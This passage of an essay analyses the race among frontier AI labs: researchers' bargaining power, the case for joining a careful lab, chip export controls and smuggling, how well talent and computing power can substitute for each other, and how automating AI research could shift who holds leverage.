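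Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. There may have been a real breach, and a lab that fears spies can't let each employee decide alone what to send outside. But the dismissals may still discourage others. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to do things that had been normal at OpenAI. If employees now hesitate to talk to METR, that also weakens one way labs could check whether a competitor is keeping a promise to slow down.

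### Joining the most careful lab

A researcher can also influence the race by choosing where to work. The simplest argument for joining the most careful lab is that somebody will probably build very powerful AI, and it should be the people who take the danger most seriously. Researchers at a frontier lab can also study the strongest models, and the lab's safety practices may spread to others. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy of tightening its safeguards as its models became more capable, and OpenAI and DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them.

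In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would let Anthropic or its competitors try. But he would feel worse about the present world without Anthropic, because he thinks it is unusually likely to share safety research, warn the public and support sensible regulation.

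The main objection is that even a careful lab speeds up the race. 80,000 Hours says that the great majority of jobs at frontier labs help bring powerful AI closer, leaving less time to prepare for it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against joining any of them. It argues that no lab has a workable approach to controlling AI smarter than people, that one more researcher will hardly improve the odds, and that a confidentiality agreement may keep any useful discovery inside the company.

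In the two-lab contest, a little extra speed is enough for this objection to succeed. Suppose again that the risk is 20% if the careful lab wins and 30% if the other one does. Ten newcomers who join the careful lab raise its chance of winning to 52.4%, which lowers the overall risk from 25% to 24.8%. But they also speed up the race, and if that raises each lab's risk by 1% of its former value, to 20.2% and 30.3%, the benefit is gone.

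If the ten come from the less careful lab instead, the risk falls to 24.5% and the number of people in the race stays the same. The case for joining a careful lab to improve its models is therefore strongest for people who already do this work at a less careful one. Newcomers can avoid most of the objection by working on safety. If ten safety researchers cut the careful lab's own risk from 20% to 19% without speeding it up, the overall risk also falls to 24.5%.

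### Would somebody else do the same work?

80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the reason many people give themselves for working at a lab they consider dangerous, which is that someone else would otherwise take the job. A lab that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. Most people also think it wrong to do harmful work even if someone else would do it instead.

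If a few hundred researchers set the pace, the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is weakest for them. In Epoch AI's example, a very good researcher has two insights for every three a superstar has. If ten superstars left the field and their replacements did two thirds as much, their lab's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 49.2%. That is more than three times the effect of losing ten people whose replacements do 90% as much.

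A researcher cannot consistently claim both that her lab would give up a lot to keep her and that her work there makes no difference, because both depend on how well the lab could replace her. An ordinary engineer may be right that somebody else would do the job, but then he has little to bargain with. A star who can bargain because she is hard to replace must also accept responsibility for more of what the lab achieves.

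By the same reasoning, a star who joins a careful lab from outside the industry improves its chance of winning more than an ordinary recruit would, but she also speeds up the race more. If a competitor would have made her discoveries a few months later anyway, she mainly affects who makes them first and when.

### When careful people gather in one lab

Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic is hiring too many of the people who care about safety. They may start to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer, and other labs, governments and nonprofits might have more use for them. He still joined, partly because he thought his particular work would do more good there, and he saw some advantage in having many colleagues with similar concerns.

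What happened to Nigeria's railways could happen to the labs that such people leave. SignalFire's 2025 figures show far more engineers moving from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way. That is consistent with this worry, but the figures don't show why people moved.

Suppose two labs each have 20 careful people among their 100 researchers, and each keeps strict tests only as long as at least 15 of its staff insist on them. With the tests, the risk is 20% whichever lab wins. Ten careful people then move from the second lab to the first. The second lab drops its tests, and its risk rises to 30%. The first lab is now more likely to win, but the overall risk has risen from 20% to 24.5%. To make up for this, the first lab would have to cut its risk below 12%.

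The result depends on whether the second lab listened to the ten researchers before they left. If it would have ignored them had they stayed, they are more useful at the first lab. Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that a lab can lose many safety-minded people and still have enough left to influence its policy.

A careful lab may not stay careful as it grows, either. A source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern about new people coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 24 August, Anthropic's culture interview for candidates includes a question about putting the mission before the future share price. The question may put off some people who care only about money, but others can easily guess the right answer.

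People who were careful when they arrived may also become less careful. Pay schemes often reward staying for several years, and people who own shares in a lab lose money if a safety measure lowers its value. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Carlsmith tried to guard against such pressures by making sure he could afford to leave, and by agreeing with Anthropic that he could write freely about everything except his work there. Shares can also make leaving easier, because an employee who has sold enough of them no longer needs the job.

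### Researchers who want to go faster

Researchers who want more speed have the same kind of bargaining power, and may have more of it. A researcher who finds her lab too cautious can credibly threaten to join a less careful rival, because she would rather work there. In the two-lab contest, her departure would cost her employer $500 million. Losing an equally good colleague who wants more caution, and whose conscience would allow her only to leave the field, would cost it $263 million. A lab that can't satisfy both therefore has a reason to favor the researcher who wants more speed.

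Google may have lost Noam Shazeer twice because it was reluctant to release products quickly. Other labs may decide to shorten their product reviews to keep researchers like him.

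## If computing power decides the race instead

If computing power explains most of the differences between labs, and the few hundred researchers matter less than their employers think, the race continues, but labs, spies and governments compete mainly for chips. Like a researcher's working time, a chip is rival (two labs can't both use its full capacity) and portable (it works as well for one owner as for another). But a lab can own a chip, and a factory can make identical ones.

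### Bidding for chips

Suppose each lab in the earlier two-lab contest for $100 billion has 100,000 chips, and its chance of winning equals its share of the chips. A lab that buys 10,000 more raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, so it would pay up to about $240,000 for each. If it gets them from its rival instead, for example by taking over the lease on a data centre, its chance rises to 55% and each chip is worth $500,000.

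The lab won't have to pay that much for long, because manufacturers can make more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The total staff of frontier labs has grown two- to threefold a year, but most of the newcomers have presumably never led a large training run. Spending more on chips therefore increases their number after a delay, while spending more on York's 200 mostly raises their pay.

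Chips also have no superstar effect, because two ordinary ones can do roughly the work of one that is twice as fast. A bidding war benefits chip makers and anyone who owns a site with a large electricity supply. A lab gains nothing from chips it can't power, and Cunningham and colleagues name power and capital as possible limits on further growth.

### Leads, leaks and thefts

A lead in chips is harder to lose than a lead in know-how. As long as everyone's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a lab with half the leader's computing power has as much as the leader had seven months earlier. Hiring the leader's researchers doesn't close that gap. To catch up, the lab has to build faster than the leader, and satellites can photograph the construction. An agreement to slow down would then be easier to keep, because each side would soon notice if the other broke it.

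A leaked recipe is of little use to a company without the chips to apply it. But between rivals with similar hardware, recipes can become more valuable when chips are scarce. If a recipe cuts the computing power needed for a training run by a fifth, the same chips can do 25% more training. For a lab with $10 billion worth of chips, that is equivalent to having another $2.5 billion worth.

Spies would have more reason to steal model weights, because a thief with enough chips to run a model but not to train it can skip training, the most expensive step. Stolen chip designs, like those Linwei Ding took from Google, could ease a chip shortage, but only for a country with a factory advanced enough to make the chips.

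### Why chips are easier to count

A government can set a numerical threshold for computing power, but not for research judgement. American export rules use "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule applies above a total of 12 million. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

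Chips of the same model perform nearly identically, while two researchers with the same job title may differ enormously in ability. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a cluster big enough for frontier training needs a large building and a lot of electricity. A government can also block a shipment of chips without splitting up families, which restrictions on researchers' movement can do. And each chip can be in only one place at a time, whereas knowledge of a training method can spread to several labs.

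Finding out where a chip goes after its sale is harder. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

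Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version allows "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive. That version also gives officials up to a year to impose the requirement. An 18-month race like the one in Gan's scenario could be mostly over by then.

### Export controls in place of visas

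The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes concern, especially about data centres in Southeast Asia. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide remote access above a set threshold to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

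Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule tightens controls on renting chips but removes an export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 as part of a framework that the government never enforced.

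Counting chips is also easier than knowing what they are used for. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, although the same chips can train a language model. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work together as a single system, so a Chinese lab might still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected centres. The lab couldn't use all 7,000 for one large training run, but it could run many smaller experiments.

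Smugglers can evade the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) repeats an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip and its cooling take 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. The estimate comes from a single firm and is hard to check. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips, so enforcement may be a problem even when officials know where to look.

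A control on computing power can work perfectly and still have a modest effect. If it halves a follower's computing power, but the follower's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it delays the follower by only seven months. That delay may decide a short race, but in a long one the control has to slow the growth itself to matter, and the follower has years to learn to make its own chips.

### Who could make a lab more careful

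If computing power sets the pace, a lab's suppliers have far more bargaining power than ten researchers who threaten to resign, who would have little. Suppose one of the two labs rents half of its chips from a cloud company. If the company cuts it off, the lab's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%, an expected loss of almost $17 billion. To avoid this, the lab would accept a safety rule that used nearly half of its computing power, unless it could quickly rent chips from someone else.

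The cloud company may not want a more careful lab, though, because it earns money when labs rent more chips. Chip makers have the same interest. Investors have power because outside investment pays for much of what labs spend, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, but many investors put money in hoping the lab would win. Governments have less to lose from a slower race and can attach conditions to a licence. The November rule uses that power to hold back China, and its stated reasons are national security and foreign policy.

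A few suppliers could agree on a safety rule more easily than a few hundred researchers could, whether the rule was good or bad. If it was bad, the people who understand the models best would have little power to stop it.

### Between the two worlds

A real lab needs both talent and computing power, and much depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a lab producing a given output at the lowest cost would increase its computing power per researcher if researchers became 1% more expensive relative to computing power. At an elasticity of zero, the lab can't replace one with the other. Above 1, replacement is easy enough that a lab with fixed computing power could keep raising its output without limit by adding talent.

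Let *K* be computing power, *L* talent and *σ* the elasticity. A common formula with equal weights gives research output as

(½*K*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. If both start at 1, doubling the talent raises output by 41%, to the square root of 2, or 1.41. At an elasticity of 0.2, *r* is −4, and doubling the talent raises output only to (½ + ½ × 2^−4)^(−¼), or 1.17. Even unlimited talent would raise it only to 2^¼, or 1.19, because the extra researchers would lack the computing power to run their experiments.

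| Elasticity | Twice the talent | Ten times the talent | Unlimited talent | Half the talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | +47% | +361% | No limit | −27% |
| 1 | +41% | +216% | No limit | −29% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | +100% | −33% |
| 0.2 | +17% | +19% | +19% | −41% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | −50% |

The last column shows that when the elasticity is low, a lab that starts with the right balance of talent and chips loses most if talent leaves, because the chips then stand idle. Such a lab also gains least from extra talent. Its researchers could therefore be hard to do without even though nobody would pay much for more of them.

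The result changes if the lab has more talent than its chips can support. With four units of talent to one of computing power and an elasticity of 0.2, losing half of the talent reduces output by only 1.4%. A low elasticity means that whichever input is in short supply sets the pace, so computing power dominates only when it is the scarce input.

Labs' budgets offer another way to estimate how much each input contributes. If a lab spends efficiently, an input's share of the research budget equals the percentage by which output rises when the lab adds 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. By this reasoning, 1% more researchers would raise research output by about a third of a percent. At an elasticity of 1, doubling talent would then add 26% rather than 41%. However, this estimate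 will be off if labs misjudge the value of researchers, because they will then spend the wrong share on them.

### Two estimates from four labs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. They compared the ratio of research computing power to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power.

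Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the labs used much more of it per employee. If research depends on computing power itself, this suggests that labs can easily substitute it for staff, and Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But the models also grew, so the price of running an experiment at nearly the size of a lab's best model rose faster than wages. If research depends on the number of these experiments, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

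So the same data put AI research near either end of the range. The first estimate, under which good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, is more plausible if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. The second, under which they can't, is more plausible if researchers have to test their ideas at nearly full size.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much for research as for training in every year. That ratio came from one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs that year. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could invalidate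 both estimates.

Whitfill and Wu described the results of several variations as similar, but in one of them, calculating the price of computing power differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and the wages come partly from job advertisements. Most importantly for the claim about a few hundred people, the model treats all staff as equally good, so even a correct elasticity for the average employee would not show how well chips could replace York's 200.

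In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. They suggested that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also proposed asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A lab could ask the same question about its ten best researchers.

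### Ideas that need large computers

Researchers also get more out of a given chip by finding better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found weak evidence that growth in computing power had improved language models more than better algorithms had since 2014. It still estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

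Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

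Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design for language models, at several sizes. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing power of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement the researchers could explain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

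Both those who credit researchers and those who credit computing power can cite this result. Eight researchers wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and by this reckoning their one idea accounted for most of a decade's progress in algorithms, which is good evidence that a few people can be decisive. But the idea helped those with large computers far more. It also spread to every lab because it was published, so it can't explain why one lab is ahead of another today.

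A shortage of chips may also keep researchers from recognising a good idea. A change worth a factor of 350 at full scale may look ordinary in a small test, and some useful changes might even look harmful. Even a brilliant researcher at a lab with few chips might therefore drop her best idea.

Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. People have also put far more effort into optimizing transformers than LSTMs. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and didn't test the choice of training data, which is a large part of many recipes. A factor of about 6.5 of the original 22,000 remains unexplained, and recipes that labs keep secret might account for some of it.

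### Choosing experiments when chips are scarce

In Epoch AI's example, a star researcher gets useful insights from three of ten experiments and a very good one from two. Suppose both keep up these rates until they have found all ten good ideas in a field. The star leads by three insights to two after ten experiments and by nine to six after thirty, but after fifty both have found all ten. The star's judgement therefore helps most when the lab has enough chips to act on it but not enough to test every idea.

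The star is also worth more when experiments are expensive. The very good researcher needs 15 experiments to get the three insights that the star gets from ten. At 36Kr's figure of 20 million to more than 100 million yuan per experiment, running five fewer saves the lab $14 million to $70 million or more. A chip shortage that makes computing power more expensive can therefore raise the amount the lab should pay her, so one would expect high pay for stars whether talent or computing power decides the race.

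This also helps to explain why star researchers go to labs with plenty of chips. Axios reports that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power, and in the example a star finds three times as many good ideas with thirty experiments as with ten. Export controls on chips may therefore also affect where researchers choose to work. If Chinese labs can't give their best researchers enough chips, some will want to leave, and China's travel approvals may partly be a response to a problem that the export controls have made worse.

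### The first computer weather forecasts

Weather forecasting went through a similar race after the Second World War. In 1950 the meteorologist Jules Charney and his colleagues published the first successful forecasts by electronic computer. They had worked day and night for 33 days on ENIAC, an American army machine that took about 24 hours to predict the next 24 hours of weather. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) compares what five countries did next.

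| Country | First computer of its own for forecasting | First regular computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

No country made regular numerical weather forecasts before it had its own computer, and four of the five started within a year of getting one. In Japan, a good research group under Shigekata Syono at Tokyo University was publishing work on numerical forecasting in 1950, but the national weather agency had no suitable computer until 1959. Poor funding and career prospects helped drive almost a dozen of Syono's students to American universities.

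Sweden owed its early start largely to Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist in the United States who moved back to Stockholm after the war, invited former colleagues from abroad and persuaded the air force to pay for regular forecasts. He also needed a computer, and by then the United States had signalled that it would tightly control computer exports. Sweden built its own, BESK, which was briefly the fastest in the world. When the Americans relaxed their controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM helped to destroy the Swedish computer industry. Restricting exports for a few years may thus create a foreign competitor, which may not survive once the restrictions are lifted.

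Britain had experts and a machine, but was still six years late. Its computer was about a fortieth as fast as the IBM machine that Japan bought in the same year. The head of its research programme preferred a more realistic model of the atmosphere that needed more computing power, and he was unenthusiastic about machines replacing forecasters. In 1965 a new director, John Mason, announced that regular forecasts would begin within about a month of his arrival. His staff asked for another six to twelve months, but they met his deadline.

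Five countries are too few to establish a general rule, and governments may have waited to buy computers until they were ready to use them, so the matching dates don't prove that the machines caused the forecasts. But neither talent nor computing power alone explains the order. Japan lacked a computer, Britain lacked both a fast computer and a director who wanted to use one, and without Rossby, Sweden might not have had either forecasts or a suitable computer so early.

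### When computing power buys researchers

Automation could end the contrast between talent and computing power by letting labs use their chips to run AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how many a lab could run. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

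The figure of 20 million AI researchers assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than present models, and that OpenAI stops serving its customers. But even 1% of that would be 200,000 researchers. If a million tokens cost $10, each AI researcher would cost $5 a day, and a human who could do no more than the AI would have almost no bargaining power.

AI researchers would also compete with each other for computing power to run experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 0.2, 20 million AI researchers could raise a balanced lab's output by only 19% until it got more chips for experiments. If the elasticity is 2.58, progress could speed up enormously. Either way, human researchers would no longer be scarce, and whoever controlled the chips would control most of the research.

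Labs would also be able to keep research judgement when researchers leave. If a model can choose good experiments, its judgement is stored in its weights, and a lab can run as many copies as its chips allow. A rival that stole the weights could do the same if it had enough chips. The theft would give it a system that can do research, as well as the finished product it would get today.

### The last human tasks

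If AI can do only part of the research, the people who do the rest may become more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, in which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and AI does 90 of them at hardly any cost. The people who do the other ten hours can complete ten projects in the time one used to take, provided the lab has enough chips. If those ten hours consist of choosing experiments, and only a few hundred people do it well, each of them may become up to ten times as productive. Once AI does the last ten hours too, the lab no longer needs these people.

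Epoch AI expects AI to make the best researchers more valuable, and thinks $100 million a year might not be enough for the people who are best at directing "an army of Claudes". But if superstars are paid so much for only a slight advantage in skill, an AI that reaches the level of a very good researcher will need to improve only a little more to replace them.

Automation can also reduce the number of future top researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that labs ask their staff how far AI tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and Anthropic has asked a similar question about one of its models. A lab that stops hiring juniors saves money now, but it trains fewer people who could lead a large training run. Experts would then become scarcer, unless AI can do their job by then.

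### How much the labs have automated

*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff statement of July 2026, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the available figures in September. The number of lines of code engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey by METR, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at about four times. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

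None of these figures measures research progress. An engineer can write eight times as much code without having better ideas, people may misjudge their own productivity, and a hundredfold increase can start from almost nothing. Models generally beat humans who have 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but they still did badly on complex debugging in the reports that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed. Other studies found that models were weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

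Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more staff or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%, roughly 1 divided by 6.5. Engineers' reports implied a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though the figure had been rising.

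At nine per cent per point, the 14-point rise in the record between May and November 2026 would still have more than tripled research productivity. That estimate is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' assessments of themselves. But the value of particular researchers can change before research reaches the 15% threshold. A lab can need far fewer people for routine experiments long before AI improves itself without help.

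Some researchers told Axios that they see a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium, because AI may eventually do more of the work of improving models. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that even clients in a very strong financial position often ask what happens if that changes. Lilian Weng, one of the most sought-after researchers, has a new job at OpenAI, reportedly working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors. Her work may reduce demand for researchers.

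Researchers who expect to lose bargaining power have a reason to use it soon, to get more pay or a stricter safety policy. But a lab that expects to need them for only two more years has less reason to give them anything lasting. It can pay them well until then, or promise a safety rule and drop it once it no longer needs them. Researchers who want the rule to last would have to get it into a contract or a law before then.
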